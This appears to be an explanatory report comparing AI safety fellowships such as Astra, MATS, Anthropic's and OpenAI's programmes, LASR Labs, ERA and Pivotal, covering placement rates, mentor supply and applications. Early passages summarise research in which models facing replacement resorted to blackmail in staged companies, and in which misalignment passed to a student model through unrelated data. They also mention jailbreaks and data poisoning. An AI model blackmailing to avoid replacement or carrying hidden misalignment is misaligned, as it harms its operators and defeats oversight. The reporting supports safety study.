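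Constellation runs the Berkeley office and, as Anthropic's recruiting partner, manages the applications and interviews. Applicants provide references, take technical tests and interviews, and finally discuss research. Anthropic's Berkeley fellows therefore work around the same people as Astra's fellows.

Mentors pitch projects, much as they do for Astra's empirical fellows, and each fellow chooses one and develops it with the mentor. The projects can vary quite a bit, but each has to fit Anthropic's research priorities and should lead to something public, usually a paper.

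In one project, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and others had a "teacher" model with a preference for owls write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on the numbers came to prefer owls too, although the numbers had nothing to do with owls. The researchers called this subliminal learning. Misalignment could spread in the same way, and rigorous filtering of the data did not stop it. The effect appeared only when teacher and student came from the same base model. This matters to developers because they often train new models on text written by older ones. The mentors included Samuel Marks of Anthropic and Owain Evans, who runs the research group Truthful AI and also mentors for Astra.

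Another group tested 16 leading models in simulated companies, where a model could read sensitive information and send emails on its own. When the models faced replacement, or their goals conflicted with the company's, models from several developers engaged in harmful behaviour, including blackmail. The situations were staged, so the results show that models can act this way but not how often they would in ordinary use. Fellows can do this kind of work without access to Anthropic's internal systems, because comparing models across developers requires only the interfaces that each developer sells.

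Two fellows working on cyber attacks, Winnie Xiao and Cole Killian, built AI agents to search smart contracts (programs on a blockchain that hold and move money) for weaknesses. The agents found flaws worth $4.6 million to a thief and two that nobody had known about. An earlier fellow's method can block a whole class of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, after developers have seen only a few examples. Anthropic calls the method a key component of its ASL-3 safeguards, which apply to models it considers risky enough to need stricter protection. This is the clearest case of a fellow's research affecting a product, though the evidence is Anthropic's own description.

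Anthropic's advertisement for the cohorts starting in May and July 2026 said that over 80% of earlier fellows had produced papers. By the autumn, Anthropic said that over 65% of more than 200 fellows had published work. The second figure may be lower only because recent fellows have had less time to publish, but the programme could also have become less selective, or its mentors busier, as it grew. Rumage attributes the 80% to the first cohort alone. If that cohort had 10 to 15 people, as planned, roughly 9 to 13 of them had produced papers.

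In January 2026 Anthropic said that over 40% of fellows in previous cohorts had received a full-time offer. Rumage gives a range of 25% to 50%, perhaps because the share varied between cohorts. In the autumn Anthropic said that over 35% of past fellows had joined it to work full-time on safety. Anthropic's two figures suggest that most fellows who receive an offer accept it. If Anthropic counted between 150 and 200 past fellows, it has hired at least 50 to 70 of them, more than twice the size of Astra's first cohort.

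### OpenAI's fellowship

On 6 April 2026, OpenAI also announced a pilot fellowship, which runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 (OpenAI, 2026). Its priorities include safety evaluation, robustness, privacy, the oversight of AI agents and serious misuse, and OpenAI welcomes people from social science as well as computing. Fellows work with OpenAI mentors and must produce a substantial output by the end, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. They can work remotely or beside the other fellows at Constellation, which also provides the email address for questions about applications.

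OpenAI gives its fellows a monthly stipend, credits for its public interface and computing support, but no access to its internal systems. This limits some safety work, because fellows can study released models but cannot inspect unreleased ones or see how OpenAI decided that a model was safe enough to launch.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026), OpenAI announced the fellowship hours after Ronan Farrow reported in *The New Yorker* that it had dissolved two teams concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Farrow also reported that OpenAI had stopped listing safety among its most significant activities in its tax filings. OpenAI must have arranged its partnership with Constellation before that day, so the timing is poor evidence that the fellowship was a response to the article. But whatever OpenAI's motives, fellows without internal access couldn't do the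 work of those teams.

Google DeepMind's safety researchers mentor early-career people through other organisations' programmes, including LASR Labs. MATS has a London stream whose mentors include Victoria Krakovna, a Google DeepMind scientist who studies whether models might scheme against their developers. One of the many projects in her stream would have a fellow build a test environment for defences against data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a model's training data. Her fellows get much of what a company fellowship offers, including a mentor on the company's safety team and a question the team cares about, but MATS covers the cost.

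### Programmes with several employers

Astra is less closely tied to employers than Anthropic's fellowship is, but Constellation includes placement services in the programme and advises fellows who are starting organisations. Only three of the 24 mentors on Astra's January 2026 list worked at AI companies, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic. Another three worked at Redwood Research and three at Coefficient Giving.

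Two members of Astra's first cohort were hired by the organisations they had worked with as fellows. Michael Chen worked with METR and joined its policy team immediately afterwards. Aryan Bhatt worked with Buck Shlegeris of Redwood, later took a job there and now runs a team. Bhatt and Shlegeris were both on the January 2026 list of mentors, about two years after Bhatt was a fellow. An employer learns much more about someone by watching them work for three months than from an interview. But fellows who want to be hired this way also have good reason to stay close to their mentor's way of thinking.

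MATS has tried to learn what employers want without tying itself to any one of them. It interviewed funders, think tanks, AI companies, non-profits, for-profit safety companies and government bodies about the people they hope to hire, so that programmes could prepare fellows better. It described the result as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. A programme can learn more from such interviews about the jobs that exist now than about research that no employer has yet thought to fund.

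The British programmes have fewer formal ties to employers, although the people around their fellows are often employers too. LASR Labs says many of its alumni have continued to work with their supervisors, and lists alumni who have gone to the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and OpenAI's dangerous capability evaluations team. At Pivotal, every fellow has an external mentor and keeps ownership of the research. Pivotal lists alumni at the UK AI Security Institute, GovAI and Google DeepMind. Others have started PhDs, joined Anthropic's fellowship or founded organisations such as PRISM Evals and Catalyze Impact.

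ERA names 27 alumni who work on the risks of advanced AI. Four are at GovAI, three at the UK AI Security Institute and two at RAND, and none is at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. This is consistent with ERA's focus on governance, since about two-thirds of its 2026 fellows are in governance tracks. But ERA chose which alumni to name, so others may work at those companies.

The list is also out of date. ERA lists Claire Dennis at GovAI, but says elsewhere on the same page that she now works on AI governance at Microsoft. It also lists Edward Kembery at GovAI, while Constellation lists him at the Safe AI Forum. People change jobs quickly in a young field, so any list of employers should include a date.

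### What the placement rates count

A placement rate is the share of former fellows working in AI safety at a stated later date. Only three of the five independent programmes publish one, and they differ in which former fellows they include and what work they count.

| Programme | Rate | Whom it counts | When | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | Over 80% | First cohort, early 2024, about 20 places | By spring 2026 | A full-time AI safety role |
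| LASR Labs | 90% | Alumni of previous cohorts, number not given | Early 2026 | Having "gone on to work" in AI safety or security |
| MATS | 80% | Fellows who finished before 2025, number not given | Winter 2025–26 | Working directly in AI safety or security |
| Pivotal | — | 129 alumni of seven cohorts | Spring 2026 | Names employers only |
| ERA | — | More than 200 fellows | Autumn 2026 | Names 27 alumni |

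A dash means the programme has not given a percentage. Anthropic's figure of over 35% is not comparable with the others because it counts only people who joined Anthropic. Some of the other fellows took safety jobs elsewhere.

Astra's rate of over 80% would be 16 or 17 of 20 fellows, so one person leaving the field would lower it by five percentage points. If 16 of the 20 work in AI safety and future fellows have the same chance of doing so, a standard 95% confidence interval for that chance runs from about 58% to 92%. LASR Labs' 90% is inside that range, so the gap between the two rates doesn't show which programme is better for a career. Constellation doesn't say how many fellows the first cohort had or how many it traced.

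LASR Labs' wording is more generous than Astra's, since someone who spent six months on a safety team and then left could still count as having gone on to work in AI safety. LASR Labs also mentions alumni doing safety research in their PhDs, and it is unclear whether it counts them. At roughly 20 people a round, the three rounds from summer 2024 to summer 2025 would have produced about 60 alumni, and a 90% rate would mean that about 54 of them found such work. This is an estimate, since LASR Labs might also include the unpaid 2023 round or leave out recent fellows who are still looking for work.

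In its call for summer 2026, MATS said it had supported 446 fellows and that about 80% of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. Eric Dhan, who works in operations at MATS, wrote to a mailing list for language researchers that the 80% covered alumni who had finished before 2025, and that 10% of the same group had co-founded AI safety start-ups that were still active. Leaving out recent fellows is reasonable, since many are still in an extension, but it means the 80% is a share of far fewer than 446 people, who came from smaller cohorts than those MATS runs now.

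MATS followed up an earlier group, the 36 fellows of its spring 2024 extension, about five months after the programme. It found that 22 (61%) were working full-time on AI safety and another eight (22%) were doing some work related to safety. The rate is therefore 61% or 83%, depending on whether part-time and partly related work counts. Twelve of the 36 were doing independent research, which is often temporary and dependent on the next grant. If all 12 were among the 22 working full-time, only ten fellows had a full-time safety job with an employer.

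Five months is also early to judge, because some fellows were probably still applying for jobs. MATS chose these fellows for an extension, so the figure would probably have been lower for the whole cohort. A placement rate cannot separate what a programme taught its fellows from how well it selected them, however and whenever it is measured.

All three published rates appear to include safety jobs at AI companies, since Constellation and LASR Labs name such companies among their alumni's employers, and 27% of MATS alumni are at AI companies, according to Michael Dickens's figures. People who think this work does harm would exclude these jobs and get lower rates. Constellation has not published how many Astra fellows work at AI companies, but if five of the 16 counted in its 80% rate did, excluding them would lower the rate to 55%.

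Coefficient Giving also hires from these programmes. LASR Labs names it among its alumni's employers, and ERA's listed alumni include Catherine Brewer, who works at Coefficient Giving and was one of Astra's January 2026 mentors. Coefficient Giving is a large funder of all five programmes, and hiring their fellows helps to raise the placement rates that a funder might use to judge them. This probably involves too few people to matter much, but it is another reason to prefer a list of jobs to a single percentage.

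### Do the fellowships supply the AI companies?

An employer close to a programme can hire fellows quickly because it has already seen months of their work, and the fellows don't need to guess which skills it wants. Their research is also more likely to reach people who can use it, as the jailbreak defence did at Anthropic. Company fellowships bring new money into a field that has relied heavily on one grantmaker. Fellows who don't get a job at the company may still benefit, because other employers can more easily assess someone who has passed a hard selection process.

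The drawback of a company fellowship is that the company decides which questions are worth asking. Anthropic's mentors can propose excellent projects on model organisms or interpretability, but they are unlikely to propose a study of whether Anthropic should stop training larger models. The former prosecutor's ERA project on corporate criminal liability would be awkward for someone hoping to work at an AI company. Company fellowships suit people who already agree with the company's research priorities, and independent programmes are a better place to test whether those priorities are right.

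Holly Elmore has objected that money spent training people for Anthropic might do more harm than good. Her objection applies to the independent programmes as well as the company ones, because their fellows also join AI companies. The usual reply is that safety has far fewer researchers than capabilities, so each newcomer to safety makes more difference. MATS estimated in 2024 that there were 500 technical safety researchers. If 10,000 people worked on capabilities (an invented figure), programmes that sent 80 people into safety and ten into capabilities would enlarge safety research by 16% and capabilities research by 0.1%.

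This arithmetic assumes that safety work doesn't also speed up capabilities. The standard counterexample is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the method to make models follow human wishes, but it also helped turn models into popular products. Researchers still disagree about whether it made AI safer overall. If much of the work on company safety teams also speeds up capabilities, the comparison between 16% and 0.1% is far too favourable.

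Some critics also count the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic among the results of earlier efforts to interest people in AI risk, and worry that recruiting more people could repeat a very harmful mistake. Their argument depends on what would have happened otherwise. Other people might well have founded similar companies a little later with less interest in safety. Facts about where alumni work don't settle this disagreement.

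They disagree more sharply about Anthropic's newer workstreams. A fellow who studies reinforcement learning or machine learning systems may well make models more capable, even if they joined for safety reasons. Anthropic's published hiring figure covers people who joined to work full-time on safety, so it does not show how many fellows the company hired for other work or how many later changed teams.

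Who pays also matters to the dispute. Anthropic pays for the trial when it hires one of its own fellows, but charitable grants pay for most of the training and selection when it hires someone from MATS. Those grants came to about $40,800 for each additional fellow in 2026. Anthropic, which offers its own fellows up to $125,000 in stipend and computing, could easily have afforded that. The grants still make sense if the funder thinks a safety team at an AI company needs people sooner than the company would find them alone. A donor who shares Elmore's view has a reason to prefer programmes whose fellows mostly go to governments and non-profits.

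## Did the programmes compete for the same mentors?

Someone at an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, probably in 2022, asked a MATS organiser whether there could be other versions of the programme, such as a rival at MIT. The organiser replied that only one of the two could survive, because only about 15 people were capable of this kind of mentoring. The remark is known from a forum comment by the person who asked, which does not name the organiser. The date is inferred from the name SERI MATS, which the programme had dropped by October 2023.

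The commenter was objecting to a post calling for more programmes to compete with MATS. The post's writer agreed that mentors were scarce but doubted that one programme could reach all of them. The writer argued that researchers with moderate experience could already take fellows, much as senior doctoral students supervise undergraduates, and that other programmes could use methods that needed fewer mentors or recruit different kinds of people. The writer tentatively welcomed competition, and would not have been surprised if in five years MATS was still the largest programme but looked extremely different, which is roughly what happened.

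The organiser was wrong about survival, since four other fellowships now run alongside MATS. The figure of 15 is harder to judge because it depends on how good a mentor has to be.

### Four mentors in two programmes

Astra's first cohort and MATS's winter cohort began on the same day. Two months earlier, on 8 November 2023, Ryan Kidd of MATS wrote in a comment on Constellation's announcement of Astra that four people were mentoring in both programmes: Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, Ethan Perez and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, and Owain Evans, who now runs Truthful AI. MATS had named all four in its call for applications.

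Four mentors would be 20% of the 20 that MATS reported for that winter, or 17% of the 23 it named. Their share of Astra's mentors is less certain. Kidd's comment names six others at Astra, so Astra had at least ten mentors and the four were at most 40% of them. According to another reply under Constellation's announcement, most advisers were not shared.

These figures describe what the programmes announced. MATS named 17 mentors in its call, and the retrospective it published after the cohort finished lists all but Shlegeris, Perez and Evans as mentors for that cohort. Those three were among the four mentors both MATS and Astra had announced, and the fourth, Hubinger, is still listed. Shlegeris and Evans appear in the retrospective only as seminar speakers, and Perez only as a mentor from the previous autumn. MATS did not explain the change. Shlegeris certainly mentored for Astra, because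 Aryan Bhatt was his fellow there. The simplest explanation is that the three chose Astra when they had to commit their time, although MATS may instead have changed how it counted mentors.

If the mentors MATS lost did choose Astra, that is the best evidence that the two programmes competed for mentors. MATS then added nine mentors who were not in the call, eight of them new to the programme, and finished with more than it had announced. The loss therefore did not shrink the cohort, though an applicant who had hoped to work with Perez would not have seen the nine as equivalent.

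MATS also asked its mentors what they would have done that winter if they hadn't mentored for it. An unstated number said they would have mentored for another programme, which MATS thought might have been one of Constellation's. For 74% of those who answered, mentoring took time from projects they were already pursuing outside MATS, and the other 26% would have spent some of the time on projects they had set aside. Research therefore seems to have been the main alternative to mentoring. But MATS surveyed only its own mentors, so the results leave out anyone who had gone to Astra instead.

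Lack of money limited MATS more than lack of mentors' time did that winter, and only two mentors took more fellows than the maximum they had set. A second programme with its own funding could therefore have given other mentors the extra fellows they had asked for without taking any from MATS.

### Shared names in 2026

Constellation published a list of 24 Astra mentors for the cohort that began in January 2026, and by June it had published a list of 45. The table shows which of them have also mentored for MATS in any season, according to MATS's mentor pages, calls for applications, former fellows and one podcast.

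| Mentor | Employer | Astra list | Mentoring at MATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buck Shlegeris | Redwood Research | January and June | Winter 2026; pitched projects in summer 2026 |
| Owain Evans | Truthful AI | January and June | Winter 2026; has a stream |
| Joe Benton | Anthropic | January and June | Winter 2026 |
| Jake Mendel | Coefficient Giving | January and June | Has a mentor page |
| Mauricio Baker | RAND | January and June | Supervised a former fellow |
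| Jan Betley | Truthful AI | June | Shares Evans's stream |
| Ryan Greenblatt | Redwood Research | June | Date unknown |
| Caspar Oesterheld | acorn | June | Winter 2023–24 |

The winter 2026 entries for the first three come from a MATS call, probably for that season, that lists ten mentors. MATS's *Truthful AI* describes the stream that Evans and Betley run, and MATS has a page for Mendel. On its home page, MATS quotes Naci Cankaya, a former fellow whom Baker supervised. Nathan Labenz named Greenblatt as a MATS mentor in his introduction to an interview with Kidd, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*.

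Five of the 24 people on the January list (21%) and eight of the 45 on the June list (18%) mentored for both programmes. Both shares are probably too low, because MATS had about 100 mentors in summer 2026 and this method finds only those whose names appear in these places. But they also include people who mentored for the two programmes in different years, as Oesterheld did. Only the three from the winter 2026 call clearly mentored for both in the same season, and they were 13% of Astra's January mentors.

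Constellation marks Benton and two OpenAI researchers as taking part through their employers' own fellowships, which Constellation helps to run. Perez and Hubinger were in both programmes' plans for 2023–24. Neither is on Astra's two lists for 2026, but both still pitch projects at MATS. Anthropic now has a fellowship in the same building as Astra, which may be why they no longer mentor at Astra.

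The programmes draw mentors from the same employers much more often than they share individual mentors. One of Astra's June mentors was independent, and the rest worked for 15 organisations. Five of these (Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood, RAND and the AI Futures Project) are also on the list of mentors' employers that Dhan circulated for MATS's summer 2026 cohort. Of the other ten, Truthful AI has its own MATS stream, and Coefficient Giving has biosecurity mentors listed by MATS. These seven organisations employed 29 of Astra's 45 mentors (64%).

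Two programmes can recruit mentors from the same employer without competing for the same person's time. Redwood had five people on Astra's June list, enough to supply two programmes with different mentors. But if both programmes depend on the same few organisations, the number of mentors they can find is limited by how many experienced staff at those organisations are willing to mentor.

Nobody seems to have published a count of shared mentors across all five programmes. Compiling one would take some work because ERA and LASR Labs settle their mentors late. The known links are individual cases, such as Robert Kirk, who worked with both LASR Labs and ERA fellows in 2026, and Gary Abel, who runs research at a biosecurity company and has mentored for MATS, ERA and SPAR. The employers that LASR Labs names for its supervisors all supply mentors to MATS, and none was on Astra's June list, so LASR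 Labs is more likely to compete for mentors with MATS than with Astra.

The programmes' staff have not behaved much like rivals. Kidd recommended Astra to applicants it suited better, and he advises Pivotal, according to MATS.

### How MATS reached 100 mentors

MATS's own figures show how much the supply of mentors grew.

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2022–23 | 58 | 17 | 3.4 |
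| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Summer 2026 | About 120 | About 100 | 1.2 |

Between the second and third rows, the number of mentors rose fivefold and the number of fellows nearly doubled. These figures are headcounts, not mentoring hours, so they don't show that mentors stopped being scarce or that each fellow now gets nearly three times as much attention.

Fellows in winter 2023–24 reported an average of three hours of mentoring a week. At that rate, the 63 fellows received 189 hours a week, or about nine and a half from each of the 20 mentors. If the average fellow in summer 2026 also received three hours, 120 fellows needed 360 hours, or 3.6 from each of 100 mentors. Each mentor would then have given much less time, because the number of mentors grew fivefold while total mentoring time roughly doubled. The true totals are lower, since when a mentor meets three fellows together for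 an hour, each fellow reports that hour.

Mentors also vary widely in how many fellows they take. Neel Nanda has worked with about 60 MATS fellows, according to MATS. That is roughly one in nine of everyone MATS has trained. Losing Nanda would affect MATS far more than losing a mentor who takes one fellow every other year.

Part of the growth comes from organisational teams. MATS now connects fellows with groups such as Anthropic's Alignment Science team, Redwood and the UK AI Security Institute. Its largest stream, the "megastream", has many mentors and a single application. At the start, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood, OpenAI and elsewhere pitch projects, and fellows have about a week to try some of them before giving their preferences. From the second week, the researcher who pitched each project is its primary mentor. Other researchers can join as co-mentors, and some become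 as involved as the primary mentor.

Co-mentoring makes it much easier to become a mentor. A researcher with one good idea and an hour or two a week can offer a project with help from a more experienced colleague, without designing a selection test or running a stream alone. Several people may also now count as mentors where one did before, which would lower the ratio of fellows to mentors even if fellows received no more help.

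Former fellows are another source of mentors. Jesse Hoogland and Asa Cooper Stickland were in MATS's winter 2022–23 cohort and were mentors there a year later. Nina Panickssery, a fellow in summer 2023, joined Anthropic and has since mentored several MATS and SPAR cohorts. Joseph Bloom was one of Nanda's fellows in early 2024, and later that year he supervised the LASR Labs team that wrote *A is for Absorption*.

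At least eight of Astra's 45 mentors in June 2026 had been fellows. Bhatt, Betley, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean took part in Astra, Thomas Larsen in MATS, Catherine Brewer and Edward Kembery in ERA, and Julian Hazell in GovAI's summer fellowship. This is the best evidence that the programmes train some of the mentors they need. If, hypothetically, one in ten of the more than 527 people MATS has trained became a mentor, they would make up about half of a summer cohort's mentors. They would presumably be less experienced than the people the organiser had in mind in 2022.

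MATS also found mentors by widening its subjects. Its biosecurity and field-building mentors include Sebastian Oehm, who runs a biotechnology start-up and was among the scientists who first warned publicly about mirror life, and Deger Turan, chief executive of the forecasting site Metaculus. The organiser who counted 15 people probably did not have mentors with these backgrounds in mind, and they do not help applicants who want to work on interpretability. The shortage also varies by subject, and in 2024 MATS planned to cut its share of mechanistic interpretability, which had featured in 37% of fellows' talks.

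Research managers probably saved mentors less time than their job description suggests. In winter 2023–24, the median mentor estimated a gain of four productive hours over the ten weeks, or 24 minutes a week. The mean was 8.9 hours, or just under an hour a week. MATS expects mentors to spend at least an hour a week with each fellow, so the saving would rarely have been enough to take on one more. Research managers may matter more to people deciding whether to mentor at all, since a first-time mentor knows that somebody else will notice if a fellow is struggling.

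MATS chose its 2023–24 mentors from people who submitted an expression of interest, and by late 2026 it was inviting applications to mentor in both main 2027 cohorts. It tries not to pay for mentoring that would happen anyway, and may give less priority to people who already have a good supply of students or recruits.

### What employers said in late 2025

More mentors did not end the shortage of senior researchers. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS, and concluded in his report that a lack of people able to supervise juniors was a major constraint on technical organisations. Each senior researcher can supervise only so many people before quality suffers, even when the organisation has the money to hire more. Organisations therefore look for recruits who need almost no supervision, which rules out most newcomers.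 Internal limits on headcount also stopped some larger organisations from hiring people they could have supervised.

MATS chose the organisations itself and held fewer interviews about governance, so the finding is better supported for technical work. MATS also has an interest in the conclusion, because it tells employers it can turn newcomers into people who need less supervision. Still, the interviewees had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem, and the finding matches what MATS's mentors said about their time in 2024.

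If senior time is this short, fellowships compete with mentors' other work as well as with one another. An hour that a Redwood researcher spends with an Astra fellow can't go to a MATS fellow, Redwood's junior staff or the researcher's own projects. A new fellowship could therefore reduce supervision elsewhere in the field even if none of its mentors had ever mentored for a rival.

The interviews also suggest that employers let staff mentor anyway because mentoring is partly recruitment. An employer short of supervisors has the most reason to see people at work before hiring them. On his personal page, Evans recommended Astra to people who wanted to join his team, mentioning its funding, its help with visas and its location in the team's offices. He expected to hire some of the fellows. An organisation with vacancies has a reason to offer more mentoring than it would out of goodwill, so mentoring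 is probably easier to get when organisations are hiring.

Programmes can also compete for mentors on length. Some interviewees thought three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Astra's five months should suit them better than ten weeks at MATS, though MATS's extension reduces the difference. Others wanted trials of only four weeks, so that they could assess four or five times as many candidates, and would give up finished research to do so. Mentors who mostly want to hire might prefer different programmes from those who mostly want a paper, even if the programmes paid fellows the same.

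### A fixed pool or a growing one?

The programmes may have divided a fixed amount of mentoring among themselves. The evidence for this is that three mentors disappeared from MATS's list in early 2024, some mentors told MATS that they would otherwise have mentored elsewhere, and supervision was still scarce in late 2025. If so, a new programme mostly moves fellows between programmes, and funders pay twice for staff and offices without getting more research training.

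The programmes may instead have brought in people who would not otherwise have mentored. MATS's 16 new mentors in winter 2023–24, its growth since then and the number of former fellows among Astra's mentors all support this reading. One MATS mentor guessed that without them, two fewer people would probably have done this kind of fellowship. Another, who also supervised interns at a Berkeley research centre, said the experience had sped up their development as a mentor by three to six months and that they would now take two or three interns instead of one or two. On average, mentors thought the programme had improved their mentoring by 18%. If the mentors' own estimates are even roughly right, mentoring one cohort makes it easier to mentor the next.

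The second reading fits the number of mentors better. A pool of 15 people could not have supplied 23 mentors to MATS in one winter, at least six others to Astra that same winter, and about 100 to MATS two and a half years later. The first reading may still describe the best-known mentors. Shlegeris and Evans have been on both programmes' lists since 2023, and their time is limited. A funder should therefore expect a new programme to add places with less experienced mentors and to compete for the most experienced ones.

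Fellows' ratings of MATS are limited evidence that the added mentors are as good as the earlier ones. The average was 9.2 out of 10 in winter 2023–24 and 9.4 in the figure Dhan gave for early 2026, but fellows rarely have another mentor for comparison, and the second figure predates the cohort with 100 mentors.

Better evidence would not be hard to collect. Each programme could publish its final list of mentors for every cohort and the hours each one gave, so that anyone could add up the total for a season. Programmes could also ask prospective mentors, before they commit, whether they would otherwise mentor elsewhere, do research or supervise their own staff. MATS has already asked a similar question and would only need to publish the share who gave each answer, ideally including people who turned MATS down.

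Astra stopped for 21 months after its first cohort, so no new survey is needed to test whether the programmes competed for mentors. If most of the people who had mentored only for Astra moved to MATS or a British programme during the break, the programmes were probably drawing on one pool of willing mentors. If most of them stopped mentoring until Astra came back, Astra had been adding to the supply. The test is imperfect because MATS began to take governance mentors in the same period and might have recruited some of these people anyway. Moves to MATS can be checked against its public page of past mentors, and six of the people who mentored only for Astra that first winter are known by name: Daniel Kokotajlo, Richard Ngo, Ajeya Cotra, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rob Long.

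## Did the programmes compete for the same applicants?

These fellowships are full-time and usually in person, so nobody can hold two at once, but people can apply to as many as they have time for. yeedrag, the student who accepted a place at Astra before a final interview at LASR Labs, recorded how long each application took in a published account of the winter 2026 round. The applications to MATS, Astra, ERA and LASR Labs took about 45 hours in total. Astra and ERA both made offers, and yeedrag turned down ERA as well as LASR Labs to go to Astra.

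### Four applications

yeedrag was a fairly typical strong newcomer, with an internship in red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and a conference paper unrelated to AI safety.

| Programme | General form | Tests and written work | Interviews | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 4 hours | 13 hours of questions from streams, 2-hour coding test, 3-hour work test | None | No offer |
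| Astra | 3 hours | 5-hour research assessment, 7 hours of work tests | 30 minutes | Offer, accepted |
| ERA | 2 hours | None | 30 minutes recorded, 1 hour live | Offer |
| LASR Labs | 2 hours | 2-hour coding and machine learning test | Invited, declined | Withdrew |

yeedrag spent more than half of their MATS application time on questions set by individual streams. They scored 600 out of 600 on the coding test, but heard of people who got in with 480 or 500. The only mentor who followed up was one yeedrag had not applied to. That mentor asked for a research proposal but did not make an offer.

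Astra let yeedrag reuse the coding score and references from the MATS application. Constellation lists four stages for Astra's empirical applicants: a first screening, a coding test with a reference check, work tests, and an interview. yeedrag also had five hours to form hypotheses on a research topic, run experiments and prepare a 30-minute presentation. Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute set written work tests too. David Lindner of Google DeepMind then interviewed yeedrag, who ran out of time on a coding problem and struggled with a research proposal from the application form. yeedrag felt the interview had been a failure, but another mentor, Scott Emmons, made an offer. Applicants to Astra's strategy and governance stream skip the coding test, and Constellation says their mentors may ask for writing samples instead.

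yeedrag applied to both ERA and LASR Labs. ERA asked applicants to record five-minute answers to questions they had seen for 30 seconds. The final interview was with Dave Banerjee of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who asked abstract questions about AI safety and existential risk. yeedrag's favourite application process was ERA's, because it prompted new thinking about the subject. LASR Labs' test covered the basics of machine learning and included ten multiple-choice questions. yeedrag guessed many of the answers, scored 544 out of 600 and reached the final round.

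MATS has since changed its process. In summer 2026, a language model removed applicants who were clearly below a minimum standard, and language models then graded the rest. For empirical research, research skills made up 50% of the grade, technical ability 35% and soft skills 15%. After grading, applicants chose streams and mentors ranked the applicants. According to MATS's *Winter 2026*, applicants may not use language models except on tests that allow it.

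The new process saves mentors from reading hundreds of weak applications, but it isn't clear how well any process picks good researchers. MATS (2026) found that in three successive cohorts, coding scores predicted who got in but had almost no relationship with the ratings mentors later gave their fellows. Some of this is unavoidable, because if a programme mostly admits people with high scores, its fellows' scores are too similar to explain much. Everything on the application form explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort. MATS concluded that selection from applications is fundamentally noisy, which is a good reason for a strong applicant to apply to several programmes.

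### Acceptance rates

yeedrag's acceptance rates are hearsay. The account gives 8% for MATS that winter and about 1% for ERA, with 3% reaching the final interview. The MATS rate is plausible. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* counts 1,296 applications that winter, so 8% would mean about 104 offers. The ERA rate looks too low. ERA had 26 fellows that winter, and a 1% rate would mean at least 2,600 applications, twice as many as MATS received.

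The programmes' own figures are patchy, and Astra and LASR Labs don't seem to have published a rate.

| Programme | Acceptance rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2025 | About 7% | 98 fellows from 1,454 applications |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 5.7% | 126 offers to 2,203 applicants |
| ERA, summer 2023 | Under 5% | About 30 fellows from more than 600 applicants |
| Pivotal | About 3% | Pivotal's description of a usual round |

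The number of fellows for summer 2025 comes from MATS's *Summer 2025*. MATS's offer rate also varies by subject. For summer 2026, MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* records offers to 6.4% of applicants who chose empirical research, 5.2% for theory, 3.8% for policy and strategy, and 2.2% for computing infrastructure. These groups overlap because applicants could choose more than one subject.

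The share of applicants who get a place somewhere can be higher than each programme's acceptance rate if people apply to several programmes. Suppose five programmes each have 30 places and receive 1,000 applications, so each accepts 3%. If nobody applies to more than one, 5,000 people compete for 150 places, and 3% of them get one. If the same 1,000 people apply to all five, up to 15% get a place. In general, if each person applies to *k* of the programmes, up to 3*k*% can get in.

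The programmes can reach 15% only by spreading their offers among different people. If each chose at random, 14% of the 1,000 would receive at least one offer (1 − 0.97<sup>5</sup>) and some would receive several. If all five preferred the same 30 people, only 3% would have an offer at first, and the programmes would have to work down their lists to fill the other 120 places. The actual overlap is somewhere between these cases, because the programmes want similar people but judge them differently. For example, yeedrag received offers from two programmes but none from MATS.

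Christopher Clay, who studies how people enter the field, has pointed out that the fellowships receive more applications a year than there are people working in AI safety. If many people apply to several programmes, the number of applications overstates how many people are turned away. Nobody seems to have counted the individual applicants. MATS and Astra could start, since some of their applicants already use the same references and coding scores for both.

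MATS's records suggest that its applicant pool is not mainly filled by weak candidates who keep applying. Such candidates are an old concern in hiring. Good candidates apply to a few places and stop, so an employer that accepts 1% of applicants isn't necessarily getting the best 1%. About 26% of MATS's summer 2026 applicants had applied before, and MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants, compared with 6.2% of first-timers. This comparison leaves out people who were rejected and gave up, so it doesn't show that applying again improves anyone's chances by that much.

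MATS attributes most of the gap between returning and first-time applicants to the early stages, but judging by its numbers, mentors seem to have mattered at least as much. Returning applicants were about 1.6 times as likely as first-timers to be among the 791 people MATS compared at the mentor stage, and within that group they were about 1.8 times as likely to be ranked.

### The calendar for 2026 and early 2027

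The table shows when the programmes ran and when applications closed. It leaves out MATS's winter 2026 cohort. A dash means a date is missing.

| Programme and cohort | Deadline | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Astra, January 2026 | 26 September 2025 | 5 January to 31 March, extension to end of June |
| LASR Labs, winter 2026 | 10 October 2025 | — |
| ERA, winter 2026 | — | 2 February to 27 March |
| Pivotal, early 2026 | 30 November 2025 | 9 February to 10 April |
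| MATS, summer 2026 | 18 January 2026 | June to August |
| Pivotal, summer 2026 | 3 May 2026 | 29 June to 28 August |
| ERA, summer 2026 | — | 6 July to 11 September |
| LASR Labs, summer 2026 | 30 March 2026 | 20 July to 16 October |
| Astra, autumn 2026 | 3 May 2026 | 14 September to 5 February 2027 |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 7 June 2026 | 28 September to 4 December |
| LASR Labs, winter 2027 | 20 September 2026 | 11 January to 9 April |
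| ERA, winter 2027 | 13 September 2026 | 18 January to 26 March |
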